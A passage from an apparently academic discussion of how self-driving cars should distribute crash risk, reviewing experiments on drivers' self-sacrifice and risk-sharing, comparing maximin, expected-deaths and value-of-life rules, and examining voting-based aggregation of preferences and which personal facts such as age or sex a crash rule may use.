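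In the first experiment, the driver and each pedestrian faced the same risk, which varied from 10% to 90%. The 94 participants became less willing to hit the wall as this shared risk rose. None of the rules considered so far easily explains this. Carrying on causes five times as many expected injuries as hitting the wall at every risk level. Leximin also always favors the wall, because the lowest chances are tied and endangering one person is better than endangering five. Even someone who counts their own life as three times more important than a stranger's should make the same choice at every risk level.

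One explanation is that people give their own safety more weight as the danger to them grows. A driver might value their own life as much as two others at a 10% risk and as much as six at a 90% risk, and so hit the wall in the first case but not the second. A value-of-life scale with one fixed number for the driver can't describe this.

The second experiment varied the two risks separately. The 276 participants were more willing to hit the wall when the risk to the pedestrians was high and when the risk to themselves was low. Almost any sensible rule would predict this, and the table shows how rarely the two main rules give different answers in this design.

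| Driver's risk at the wall | Pedestrians' risk 10% | Pedestrians' risk 50% | Pedestrians' risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Both rules: wall | Both rules: wall | Both rules: wall |
| 50% | Expected injuries: tie. Leximin: carry on | Both rules: wall | Both rules: wall |
| 90% | Both rules: carry on | Expected injuries: wall. Leximin: carry on | Both rules: wall |

The rules make clearly opposite choices only when the driver's risk is 90% and the pedestrians' is 50%. Hitting the wall then means 0.9 expected injuries instead of 2.5, but it exposes the driver to a greater risk than any pedestrian would otherwise face. People's overall tendency to respond to both risks is therefore weak evidence of which rule they had in mind.

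The third experiment is a better test. It gave 111 participants five levels of risk to the driver. For each level, they could set how high the risk to the pedestrians had to be before the car would hit the wall instead. They could also tell the car always to hit the wall or always to carry on. Always hitting the wall resembles what Philosophical Disquisitions calls a "heroic self-sacrifice" algorithm, and always carrying on resembles what it calls a "Randian" one, after the novelist Ayn Rand, which puts the driver's interests first.

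Suppose the driver would face a 50% risk at the wall. A car that minimises expected injuries would switch to the wall once each pedestrian's risk was above 10%, because five 10% risks add up to the driver's 50%. A car following leximin would wait until each pedestrian's risk reached 50%. People's average threshold was below the driver's risk at every level, and it rose more slowly than that risk. On average, people were willing to put the driver in greater danger than any pedestrian would have faced, which violates maximin.

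The average may not describe any one person, though. The researchers counted "always hit the wall" as a threshold of 0 and "always carry on" as 100. If half the participants always chose the wall and the rest followed maximin, the average threshold would be half the driver's risk, even though nobody had chosen that threshold. The experiment shows that maximin doesn't describe the whole group, but some participants may still have followed it.

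What people were told about others' choices also affected their own. In the fourth experiment, the driver's risk was always 90%. De Melo and colleagues told some of the 200 participants that most people in earlier studies had chosen the wall and told others that few had. Those who heard that the choice was common chose the wall more often. Any weight fitted to such decisions therefore depends partly on what people believe is normal.

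In other experiments, the rate at which drivers sacrifice themselves varies widely. Among those that Pucci and Gagliardi review, one with 40 participants found a rate of 82%, and drivers were more likely to save others when their own chance of survival was higher. Another, with 189 participants, found a rate of 70% when five to seven pedestrians were in danger. A third found no self-sacrifice, but it had only 15 participants. A designer could use such varied results to support almost any weight on the passenger's life.

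### Sharing out small risks

Most driving involves much smaller risks than these. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of 1,807 Germans to choose among 99 positions, from left to right, for a self-driving car between two other road users. Moving the car closer to one vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved. The overall chance of a collision was very small and was lowest in the middle. Each participant saw one situation, with between one and five people in a neighbouring car.

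This design distinguishes the rules much more clearly than the tunnel does. Suppose the yellow car is empty, the left-hand car has five people in it, and the right-hand car has one. In the middle, the chance of hitting either car is a small number q, so the expected deaths are 5q + q = 6q. If the risk rises exponentially at the same rate on both sides, minimising expected deaths means moving right until the chance of hitting the left-hand car falls to about 0.45q and the chance of hitting the right-hand car rises to about 2.24q. Expected deaths are then about 4.47q, a reduction of a quarter. But the total chance of a collision rises by about a third, from 2q to 2.68q.

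Under maximin, the car stays in the middle because moving right would raise the single person's risk above q. A car that only tries to avoid collisions would also stay in the middle.

On average, people moved the yellow car away from the fuller vehicle. Krügel and Uhl's fitted line implies a shift of about nine positions between a situation with one person on each side and one with five against one. The shift was modest, but the pattern held for every pair of mirror-image situations, so it can't be due to a preference for one side of the road. This pattern counts against both maximin and simple collision avoidance as descriptions of the average choice. It is harder to say whether people moved the car far enough to minimise expected deaths, because that depends on how steeply they thought the risk rose.

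Some participants imagined themselves riding in the yellow car. Moving away from the middle raised their own risk of death, since either collision would kill them. A passenger who cared mostly about their own survival would have stayed near the middle. But these participants moved the car about as much as those who imagined it empty, and Krügel and Uhl found no significant difference between the two groups.

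Krügel and Uhl worried that people might not have realised they were increasing the danger to themselves. In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 99 correctly said that a collision was least likely in the middle, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the result. But imagining oneself in a car on a screen is a weak substitute for riding in one, and the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with money that participants lose if their car crashes.

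Their result contrasts with earlier work by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives but preferred to ride in cars that protected them. The size of the risk might explain the difference. Many people would enter a burning building to save a child if they had a good chance of getting out, but not if they were certain to die. This fits the first tunnel experiment, where people became less willing to hit the wall as the risk increased. If so, the passenger counts for about as much as anyone else in ordinary driving but for more in an emergency. But the studies used different people, countries and scenarios, so the comparison is only suggestive.

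Germans don't seem to be unusual in this respect. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended the research to eight countries and nearly 11,000 participants. They found very similar preferences across countries, with most people considering how severe an accident would be as well as how likely it was. Participants did not give cyclists significant special treatment. In the German study, participants had given cyclists slightly more room than a car with one passenger, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

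### Staying in the lane

When people don't know the outcome, they may fall back on what a car would normally do. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) ran two studies with a total of 1,638 participants. They asked how a car should act when the probabilities were known and when they weren't, and how people judged its behaviour after someone had been harmed. The car could either stay in its lane and brake, or swerve (Lab Manager, *To Crash or Swerve?*). Participants tended to prefer the default, which was to stay in the lane.

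Neither expected deaths nor maximin depends on the lane a car is already in. A designer could add a fixed penalty for leaving it, much as the regression models corrected for the starting lane. The penalty was small when people knew exactly whom the car would hit. In the 2017 experiment, it would keep a driver in the same lane about 62% of the time if the two obstacles were equally valuable, and it disappeared when drivers had only one second. In the first of the two 2019 studies, it was estimated at 1.4 on the model's scale, compared with 9.5 for the preference for children. It might well matter more when the consequences are uncertain, because there is less information to outweigh it.

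People also judge drivers by more than the harm they cause. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary traffic situations in which nobody's life was at stake. They varied the driver's character (good or bad intentions), whether the driver followed the rules, and whether there was a collision. Their first study tested 457 professional ethicists, about half of whom read descriptions while the others watched video clips. Their second tested members of the public. The driver's character had a strong and consistent effect on how acceptable people found the behaviour, while rule-breaking and collisions had less reliable effects.

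The ethicists mostly agreed with one another even though they favoured different moral theories, but this doesn't show that they would agree about a crash. The experiment measures judgements such as whether to excuse someone for speeding to hospital with an injured passenger. A car has to make a harder kind of judgement, such as how much extra risk its speed may impose on a pedestrian.

### Comparing the rules with people's choices

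The table compares three rules with the main findings. It uses leximin instead of maximin because some findings involve ties. In the value-scale column, each person has a fixed weight.

| What people did | Fewest expected deaths or injuries | Leximin | Value scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit one adult to spare two, four or six | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Spared a child over an adult when one was certain to be hit | Tie | Tie | Fits |
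| Hit the wall less often as everyone's risk rose equally | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Set an average threshold below the driver's own risk | Fits | Fails | Fits if the driver counts as less than five pedestrians |
| Moved the car away from the vehicle with more people | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| Preferred to stay in the lane | Fails | Fails | Fails without an extra penalty |

Leximin does well in the first row only because of its tie-break. Maximin+ would have chosen at random, but 182 of the 189 drivers in the virtual-reality experiment spared two people over one. When the risks are unequal, leximin predicts that the number of people at risk will no longer affect the choice. The last two experiments that varied this number suggest that it still affects people's choices on average.

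The value scale fits more of the findings, but partly because it has more numbers to adjust. Researchers can give children a higher weight after seeing that people spare them. The scale is more likely to fail when predicting choices in a new situation, and the passenger's weight doesn't seem to carry over from small risks to large ones.

This makes it hard to predict what people would choose in the braking-or-swerving case. If they minimise weighted expected deaths, they will brake only if the passenger counts for more than about 1.55 pedestrians. The German drivers gave themselves little or no extra weight, and König reports that drivers in virtual reality valued their own avatar only slightly above others. Both results suggest that people would swerve. In the tunnel, however, a driver who counts as w pedestrians should switch to the wall when the pedestrians' risk reaches w/5 of the driver's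 own. An average threshold below the driver's risk implies only that w is less than five, so w could still be well above 1.55, which would favour braking.

If people did brake, we still wouldn't know why. They might want to protect the worst-off person, they might weight the passenger at 2, or they might just prefer to stay in the lane. None of the experiments above separates all three reasons, but two changes to the case would together do so. If we put a hundred pedestrians in the road, someone who weights the passenger at 2 would swerve, while a follower of maximin and someone who prefers to stay in the lane would both still brake. If we swapped the survival chances of the two actions, so that braking endangered the passenger and swerving endangered the pedestrians, the follower of maximin would swerve, while the person who prefers to stay in the lane would still brake.

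## Should a machine copy the judgements people make?

Even if researchers knew exactly how people would choose in the braking-or-swerving case, a designer would still have to decide whether the car should do the same. Reporting their 2017 experiment, Sütfeld and colleagues argued that moral intuitions have no "ground truth" that holds in every context. They concluded that designers should base a machine's decisions in each context on people's decisions in that context.

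Keeling (2017) criticises both steps in a short commentary. He reads the first as a commitment to particularism, the view that no set of general principles settles what is right in every case, and objects that varying intuitions don't establish it. This seems correct, because a single principle can give different answers in different contexts. For example, minimising expected deaths makes the car swerve in the original case but brake if swerving would certainly kill the passenger. Intuitions can also vary with morally irrelevant details, such as how a case is presented. Far more people push the man off the footbridge in virtual reality than approve of pushing him in a written survey.

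Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018), in *Response*, answered that their findings don't depend on particularism, the view that the right action depends on the details of each case. They wanted to learn how people behave in traffic, and if behaviour varies with context, the experiment should resemble traffic. That is a good defence of using virtual reality, but not of the claim about how to program cars. Particularism wouldn't support that claim either, since a particularist can think that most drivers get it wrong.

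### From what drivers do to what a car should do

Keeling's second objection is that facts about what people do don't settle, or even suggest, what a car ought to do. Saying they don't even suggest it goes too far, because philosophers routinely treat judgements about cases as evidence. For example, one argument against maximin is that it can add 45 expected deaths to raise one person's chance of survival by 0.001. This argument works only because readers find that result unacceptable.

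Sütfeld and colleagues therefore need an extra premise. They could say that people's judgements are evidence of what is right, or that people who share the roads are entitled to decide how cars behave there, even if they decide badly. The two premises require different data. If judgements are evidence, researchers should discard those made in haste or ignorance. But if people are entitled to decide, researchers can't discard an answer just because it seems mistaken, and they need a fair sample of everyone affected, which 105 volunteers are unlikely to be.

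Keeling also argues that drivers can't think clearly in an emergency, whereas designers can take their time, so we should expect better decisions from the car. Sütfeld and colleagues reply that drivers made similar choices under both time limits, and that those with four seconds chose too consistently for their critical thinking to have broken down.

But four seconds is still very short compared with the months designers have, and people can be consistent without thinking carefully. Most of the consistency came from ranking humans above animals and animals above objects. The researchers accept that longer limits need testing, and in their 2017 paper they describe earlier experiments that give some reason to expect a difference. In one, people had to either answer within eight seconds or think for three minutes first. In difficult cases such as the footbridge, the rushed group was less willing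 to sacrifice one person to save several. In another, a persuasive argument could change people's moral judgements only if they had extra time to consider it.

Keeling's argument counts against copying hurried choices, but not against using surveys that let people think as long as they like.

### What moral theories leave open

Keeling suggests using one of our best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism. Sütfeld and colleagues point out that philosophers don't agree on which theory is right. This disagreement is a real problem because full aggregation and some forms of contractualism give opposite answers in the braking-or-swerving case. Their other objection, that calling a theory "best" puts it on a quantitative scale, is less convincing, because we can think one argument better than another without measuring either.

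They add that a utilitarian car might steer towards a cyclist who wears a helmet, because that cyclist is more likely to survive. But the same can happen under any rule that considers chances of survival, including maximin. A value-of-life scale avoids the problem only if it ignores how badly each person would be hurt.

Their point about quantities is stronger. Telling a car to minimise harm doesn't specify how many broken legs are as bad as one death, and people's considered trade-offs could help supply a number. Keeling's own analogy is compatible with this. He imagines cars that improve through learning, and says their moral decisions should start from a good theory, just as their other decisions could start from expected utility theory instead of imitating human drivers. But expected utility theory is only a way to combine probabilities with values, and the values have to come from somewhere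 else. The coefficients from the 2017 experiment can't supply those values because the coefficients have no fixed zero, but an experiment that varied the risks might.

Sütfeld and colleagues also say they don't want cars to copy people uncritically. Designers can change a coefficient or leave out a factor to comply with the law or a moral principle. For example, a designer who thinks age shouldn't matter could give a boy and a man the same coefficient, so the model would weigh their lives equally. This is much easier than finding and removing a preference based on age in a large neural network.

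However, the designer can't learn from the data which coefficients to change. Someone who removes the gap between the boy and the man but keeps the gap between the man and a dog is relying on the principle that species matters and age doesn't. The more the designer edits, the less the result depends on what people chose. Used this way, the experiment provides a first draft and shows where a theory conflicts with common intuitions. This claim is much weaker than the one in the 2017 paper, and Keeling's objections do little to undermine it.

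### Bias in the training data

Leben has a separate objection to learning ethics from human behaviour. A learning system needs feedback, so somebody must decide which responses count as correct. If the standard is human judgement, the machine will pick up human biases. He cites a study in which April Bleske-Rechek and her colleagues asked people whether they would divert the trolley towards one person to save five:

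| Person on the side track | Share who would divert the trolley |
|---|---|
| Stranger | 77.4% |
| Cousin | 51.8% |
| Aunt, uncle, niece, nephew or grandparent | 47.4% |
| Parent or sibling | 34.3% |

This example is less worrying than it looks. Someone who refuses to kill their own mother may not be making a mistake, although a public machine shouldn't favour her. Pooling many people's answers would also remove most of this bias, because each person favours different relatives.

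Pooling many people's judgements doesn't remove the biases they share. People who took the Moral Machine survey favoured those with higher social status, and asking another million similar people would only measure that preference more precisely. Leben also mentions that many people throughout history have grown up approving of slavery. A machine that learned from the majority in a society where most people approved of slavery would copy that judgement.

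We need a standard to call a preference a bias. Leben gets his from his theory of cooperation, but we don't need a complete theory to see that a choice shouldn't depend on the order in which someone reads the facts. In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose that machines both learn from people and follow principles. They use kidney allocation as a test case and want to avoid errors due to ignorance, confusion and bias. Ignorance is probably the easiest to correct, since researchers can supply the missing facts and ask again. To correct bias, they have to decide which differences between patients matter.

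### Letting models of voters decide

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose to settle such questions by a kind of vote. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask each voter to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model to each voter's answers, so that it can predict their choices in new cases.
3. Combine all the voters' models into one summary model.
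4. In an emergency, use the summary model to choose among the available actions.

The last step applies only if the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

The data were about 18 million comparisons that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine. Each outcome has 23 features, which include whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each kind. A voter's model scores an outcome by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. As in the models of the 2017 experiment, the larger the difference between two scores, the more likely the voter is to choose the outcome with the higher one. The summary model uses the average of all the voters' weights, and the car picks the action with the highest score.

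Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, once there is a single summary model of this kind, the highest-scoring action is a winner under nearly every common voting rule. The method of combining opinions still matters, because step 3 has already combined them. Suppose three voters all minimise weighted expected deaths in the braking-or-swerving case. Two count the passenger as one pedestrian, and the third counts the passenger as four. If they vote on the action, swerving wins by two to one. If the designer averages their weights, the passenger counts as two pedestrians, which is above the threshold of 1.55, so the car brakes.

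Such conflicts may be rare. When Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model with a simulated vote among the individual models, the two picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. But this test measures only how much is lost by averaging, not how well the individual models represent the voters. Each voter made only about 14 comparisons, too few to determine 23 weights. In simulations with ten features, models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when fitted to 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% when fitted to 100.

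A related project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, avoided some of these problems. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who already understood how the charity distributes food. Many made as many as 100 comparisons, and the models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. This project seems a better precedent for a hospital to follow than a website that anyone can visit.

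### How much say does a minority get?

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine what averaging does when a population contains two groups that disagree. To keep the problem simple, they assume that everyone within a group has the same weights and that both groups' lists of weights have the same overall size. They then ask how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. Their formula gives these results if everyone is honest:

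| Share of all choices on which the groups disagree | Minority of 10% | Minority of 30% | Minority of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Wins 9% of disputes | 28% | 39% |
| One half | 7% | 26% | 37% |
| Five sixths | 2% | 13% | 26% |

The minority always wins less than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

Averaging people's judgements works even less well when some people answer dishonestly. Suppose 70% of people care only about saving more lives, with weights of 1 for numbers and 0 for youth. The other 30% care only about sparing the young, with weights of 0 and 1. If everyone answers honestly, the averages are 0.7 and 0.3. But the majority can report weights of 0.90 and −0.43, as if it wanted to spare the old. The averages then become about 0.63 and 0, so youth no longer counts and the majority wins every dispute. The minority can't improve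 its position by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two sides' reports are stable, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own. If the groups are nearly equal in size and nearly opposite in their views, no stable pair of reports exists.

People who answered a few questions on a website probably weren't planning this carefully, though a car company or pressure group might if it knew the answers would control real cars. A more immediate problem is that the model gives larger weights to people who answer very consistently, so they have more influence on a plain average than people who answer less consistently.

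Other methods also have drawbacks. If the designer takes the median of each weight instead of the average, the majority in this two-group model wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest. If the designer instead follows the preferences of one voter picked at random, a 30% minority gets its way in 30% of disputes, on average, and nobody has a reason to lie. But two cars in identical emergencies could then act differently, and one might be following a voter with appalling views.

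It isn't obvious that a minority of voters should win disputes in proportion to its size. That makes sense if voters are entitled to a share of control, but if their answers are evidence of what is right, a group that thinks poor people's lives matter less shouldn't win any. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) takes the second approach and looks for rules whose results come as close as possible to an approximate ethical truth.

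### Combining values and combining opinions

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish two tasks that voting proposals tend to conflate. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on an action, such as the risks to the passenger and the two pedestrians. Social aggregation combines different people's opinions about what to do. They claim that social aggregation can't replace moral aggregation and only moves it elsewhere, often where it is harder to see.

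A direct vote on the braking-or-swerving case moves the moral aggregation from the car to the voters. If 60 people vote to swerve and 40 to brake, the car can swerve without weighing anyone's risk against anyone else's, but each voter had to weigh those risks before voting. Baum and Slavkovik predict this shift, so the vote isn't a counterexample to their view. The shift isn't much of an objection to the vote, though, if the vote was meant to let people do the weighing themselves.

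Their claim is stronger when the car meets a case that nobody has voted on. The car then needs a model, and the form of the model limits which moral views it can represent. The Moral Machine's outcomes didn't include probabilities, as Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a designer accounts for risk by adding up everyone's risk of death, with the passenger's risk multiplied by some weight. No weight can represent the view of a voter who believes in maximin, so the designer has excluded that view before counting any votes. With a hundred pedestrians in the road, the maximin voter still wants the car to brake, which requires a passenger weight above 77. But if there is only one pedestrian, whose chance of surviving is 0.39 when the car brakes, the same voter wants it to swerve, which requires a weight below 0.97.

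A richer model could let people vote for rules as well as weights, but the car would still have to combine the rules. One method that Baum and Slavkovik describe gives each moral view a probability and multiplies it by the value that view assigns to each action. Suppose the designer follows the vote and gives minimising expected deaths a probability of 60% and maximin 40%. Swerving is better by 0.32 expected deaths, and braking is better by 0.10 in the lowest chance of survival. Multiplying gives 0.19 in favour of swerving and 0.04 in favour of braking, so the car swerves. But the two figures measure different things, and the votes don't determine how to convert one into the other. If the designer counts each point of the lowest chance five times as much, braking gets 0.20 and the car brakes.

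*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) raises another problem for learning from people's choices, which is that plausible principles can rank actions in a circle. Its main examples are about the welfare of future populations, but the problem can arise elsewhere. Treating close chances of survival as ties, for example, can put action Y above X, Z above Y, and X above Z. A machine that learns a score for each action has to violate at least one of these preferences, however much data it has.

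People's judgements can form a circle, in which Y is better than X, Z is better than Y, and X is better than Z. Eckersley suggests letting the machine treat some comparisons as undecided. He proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must be undecided, because if only one were, the others would settle it. For example, if Z is better than Y and Y is better than X, then Z is better than X. Hospital software could pass the undecided cases to a doctor. In an emergency, a car can't wait for a person to decide, so its designer would still have to give it a rule for choosing.

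Some decisions may not need a vote. Baum and Slavkovik draw on a condition from the economist Amartya Sen, which leaves certain matters to the individual even if most people would choose differently. One such matter might be how much risk a passenger accepts when alone on an empty road.

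## Which facts about a person may the rule use?

Suppose a car can't avoid hitting one of two pedestrians. The 80-year-old would have a 0.40 chance of surviving the impact, and the 20-year-old a 0.70 chance. Maximin makes the car hit the younger pedestrian, because the lowest chance of survival is then 0.70 instead of 0.40. Minimising expected deaths gives the same answer, with 0.30 deaths against 0.60. Both rules value the two lives equally, but they put the younger person at risk because of her age.

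Age can have the opposite effect in a value-of-life scale. If the scale values the younger pedestrian's life more than twice as highly as the older one's, the car hits the older one. Counting life-years has the same effect. If the younger pedestrian can expect to live another 60 years and the older one another 8, hitting the younger one loses 18 expected life-years and hitting the older one loses 4.8. Most people in the surveys would also spare the younger person.

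Age can affect the estimate of what will happen to somebody, or it can affect how much their death matters. A survival rule needs age only for the estimate. A value-of-life scale can also rank people directly by age or social status, unless the designer removes those factors, as Sütfeld and colleagues suggest designers could. If a car ignored age altogether and gave both pedestrians the same estimate, it would choose between them at random, and expected deaths would average 0.45 instead of 0.30.

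### Physical and social facts

Leben lets his ethics engine use a fact about a person if it affects how much life, health or other primary goods they will have. In practice, he allows physical facts, such as age, sex, size, bodily functioning and location. He excludes social facts, which depend on a person's relations with others. He classes race, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, personality, intelligence, occupation, class and political attitudes as social. He classes being a passenger or a pedestrian as physical, because it only means being inside or outside a vehicle.

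He excludes social facts partly because people within a group vary so much that membership is weak evidence about any one of them. Even if ice fishing is more popular in Norway than in Italy, that is little reason to think that Carla, who is Norwegian, enjoys it. He also thinks such inferences are disrespectful, even when they are correct, because they treat somebody as an interchangeable member of a group. He considers respect for people as individuals a primary good.

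Both reasons also count against using age. If 40 out of 100 people in their eighties survive a certain impact, the car assigns a very fit 80-year-old a 0.40 chance of surviving it, though her own chance may be 0.60. She is judged by her group, just as Carla was. Leben replies that age, size and sex are intrinsic features of an individual and don't involve relations to other people. That is true, but the survival rate of other 80-year-olds isn't an intrinsic feature of her. A better defence is that age, unlike religion, predicts survival in a crash.

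However, this defence would allow the rule to use some social facts. Poor people may live further from a good hospital, in which case class predicts survival too. Opportunity is also a primary good, and Leben's way of measuring it would allow social facts as well. His example is a university where women make up half the surrounding population but only 1% of the faculty, from which he infers that something is restricting their opportunities. If he is right, gender affects a primary good and passes his test, yet he says robots should be unable to detect gender. This matters little in a crash, where only survival counts, but a robot that distributes opportunities can't take account of discrimination without information about who suffers from it.

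Sex and gender are hard to separate in practice. Leben allows biological sex and excludes gender, but a car's camera can't observe biological sex directly. The car would have to infer it from clothes, hair and build, and clothes and hair are largely social.

Leben calls the Moral Machine survey misguided and dangerous because it asked people to choose between victims such as doctors, criminals and homeless people. But some of its characters were athletic or overweight, and his engine could use those physical facts if they predicted survival. The survey's question seems wrong because it invites people to value an overweight person's life less. A clearer rule would let the car use a fact to predict what will happen to somebody, but not to decide how much that matters. This would exclude ranking people by occupation and allow the car to use age in its estimates, without requiring a list of which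 facts are social.

### Proxies

Leben thinks the way to prevent discrimination is to restrict the information a robot has when it decides, instead of regulating its decisions. He is responding to the roboticists Alan Winfield and Noel Sharkey, who warned that police and medical robots trained on human judgements could absorb human prejudices. His remedy deals with the simplest version of the problem, since a robot that can't represent race can't apply a rule about race. But other facts that the robot is allowed to use can carry the same information.

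Suppose rescue software can send its only crew to one of two injured people, both of whom will die without help. One lives near a hospital in a rich district and would have a 0.70 chance of survival with the crew's help. The other lives in a poor district further away and would have a 0.50 chance. A rule that maximizes expected lives saved sends the crew to the rich district. Leximin does the same, because one person is left with no chance either way, and the other's chance is higher if the crew goes to the rich district. The software has no data on income, but over many emergencies it will send more help to the rich.

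In a collision, the bias would run the other way. If occupants would have a 0.95 chance of surviving an impact in a new car and a 0.80 chance in an old one, both rules direct the crash towards the new car, whose owner is probably richer. A lower chance of survival therefore protects people when a machine chooses whom to hit, but can count against them when it chooses whom to rescue.

Designers have to compare results across groups to find either pattern, because checking a list of permitted inputs won't reveal it. This comparison requires data on the social facts that Leben wants to withhold, but engineers can use that data in testing without giving it to the car.

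### Uneven data and missed pedestrians

A survival rule also depends on how many accidents of each kind the database contains. Suppose it has records of 10,000 men and 200 women in a certain type of collision, and that 88% of the men and 80% of the women survived. If the software ignores sex, it estimates a survival chance of about 0.88 for everybody. Now suppose a car must hit either a woman in this type of collision or a man at an angle that gives him a 0.85 chance of survival. It will hit the woman, because its estimate for her is higher. Her true chance is 0.80, so with the correct figure both maximin and minimising expected deaths would have led it to hit the man.

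Adding sex to the model corrects this error, but each further division leaves fewer records in each group. Perhaps only ten of the women were over 75. If their true chance of survival is 0.80, a sample of ten will show seven survivors or fewer about a third of the time, and nine or ten survivors more than a third of the time. Maximin is particularly sensitive to such errors because the lowest estimate can determine its choice. Where sensors can't supply a person's age or size, Leben has the car assume an average value. The car then treats a frail person as sturdier than they are and protects them too little.

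The car's risk estimates leave out anyone it fails to detect. Suppose its cameras miss 1% of adults and 5% of children. If there is an adult in one lane and an undetected child in the other, the car registers the child's lane as empty and steers into it. It would do this even if the rule gave children ten times the weight of adults. Equal treatment therefore depends on the detection system's error rates as well as on the rule, and an average error rate for all pedestrians can hide the difference between groups.

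### People, animals and objects

A machine also has to classify what it detects before it can apply a survival rule. Leben puts humans in the top tier, animals in the second and objects in the third, so his engine would kill a dog to spare a cyclist even a tiny risk of a cut.

Leben thinks that animals have preferences and that farm animals can be said to cooperate with people, so somebody in the original position must consider that they might turn out to be an animal. To argue that animals still matter less, he borrows from the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who held that one pleasure is higher than another if nearly everybody who has experienced both prefers it. Nobody has lived as both a person and an animal, but Leben thinks people know enough about animals' lives to predict that anyone would prefer a human one.

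Even if they would, it doesn't follow that no benefit to an animal can justify any risk to a human. Someone who might turn out to be either the squirrel or the driver could prefer the driver's life and still accept a tiny risk of a scratch as the driver to avoid certain death as the squirrel. Maximin makes the problem worse, because a rule that puts the worst position first should favour the squirrel if a squirrel's life is the worse position to be in. Leben avoids this by applying maximin within each tier, but his argument from preferences doesn't justify separating the tiers.

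One could also use the argument to rank humans. Most people would prefer a healthy life to one of constant pain, but a car shouldn't therefore put healthy people in a higher tier. Leben considers a similar objection about race and answers that someone with an equal chance of being European or Asian, who knew enough about both lives, would value them equally. That answer works for race but not for painful illness, so the tiers need some other support, such as a difference in what humans and animals are capable of, or a practical need for a simple order.

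### Who is worst off?

Once the machine has decided whom to count, under maximin it protects the worst-off person. That could be the person with the lowest final chance of survival, or the person whose chance falls most from where it started. The difference matters most when one person is already frail.

Suppose a healthy cyclist pulls out in front of an automated ambulance carrying a patient who has a 0.50 chance of surviving the day. Braking hard would spare the cyclist but harm the patient, while braking gently would harm the patient less but might not avoid a collision.

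| Action | Patient's final chance | Cyclist's final chance | Patient's loss | Cyclist's loss | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Brake gently | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.72 |

If the worst-off person is the one with the lowest final chance of survival, the ambulance brakes gently, because that leaves the patient with a chance of 0.48 rather than 0.45. If it is the person who loses the most, the ambulance brakes hard, because the largest loss is then 0.05 rather than 0.20. Braking hard seems clearly better, because braking gently exposes the cyclist to a one-in-five chance of death to improve the patient's chance by only 0.03.

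But comparing losses can disadvantage frail people. Suppose the patient's chance of survival is only 0.15. Braking hard would reduce it to 0.05, while braking gently would leave it unchanged but reduce the cyclist's chance from 1 to 0.89. The cyclist's loss of 0.11 would be larger than the patient's loss of 0.10, so the ambulance would brake hard and take away two thirds of the patient's chance. The expected deaths are almost the same, 0.95 for braking hard and 0.96 for braking gently. Many people would favour the patient here because she is already so badly off.

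A designer could compare what share of their original chance of survival each person keeps. In the table, braking hard leaves the patient with 90% of hers, while braking gently leaves the cyclist with 80% of his, so the ambulance brakes hard. With the sicker patient, braking hard would leave her with 33% and braking gently would leave the cyclist with 89%, so it brakes gently. This seems a good compromise except when somebody is close to death. To stop a patient's chance from falling from 0.002 to 0.001, the ambulance would reduce the cyclist's from 1.00 to 0.51.

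Leben's crash algorithm compares people's final chances of survival, but his later engine compares changes in those chances, so it must define their starting chances. For example, a pedestrian who has fallen in front of a car might have a 0.05 chance of survival if the car stays on course. If it swerves, she will be safe and the passenger's chance will fall from 1.00 to 0.99. If the car measures changes from what would happen if it stayed on course, staying lowers nobody's chance and swerving lowers the passenger's by 0.01, so the car runs the pedestrian over. To avoid this, it has to measure from before she fell, so that staying on course lowers her chance by 0.95.

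But if the car looks back to before the pedestrian's fall, it's unclear why the ambulance shouldn't look back to before the patient's illness. The patient's starting chance would then be close to 1.00. She would lose 0.55 if the ambulance braked hard and 0.52 if it braked gently, so it would brake gently, as it would if it compared final chances. The two meanings of "worst-off" always agree when everybody starts at 1.00. The disagreement is over which existing misfortunes the machine should take as given, and appealing to the worst-off person doesn't settle that.

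In a note, Leben considers multiplying a person's chance of survival by their quality-adjusted life years, which are the years they have left, with years in poor health counting for less. Someone with a 0.5 chance of survival and 30 such years would score 15, while someone with a 0.8 chance and 5 years would score 4. He thinks somebody behind the veil of ignorance might favour saving the person with more years left, though he expects public outrage and admits that the idea does not fit easily with Rawls's theory.

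Maximin over final scores has the opposite effect. Suppose another action would give A a 0.2 chance of survival and B a 0.9 chance, for scores of 6 and 4.5. B is the worst-off person because B has few years left, and this action raises B's score from 4 to 4.5. The engine therefore chooses it, which lowers A's chance by 0.3 and raises B's by 0.1. If the engine instead compares losses from the full 30 and 5 years, A loses 15 under the original action and 24 under the alternative, so the engine chooses the original action and protects A. The same medical fact can therefore count for or against an old or ill person, depending on how the designer defines "worst-off".

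### The cyclist with a helmet

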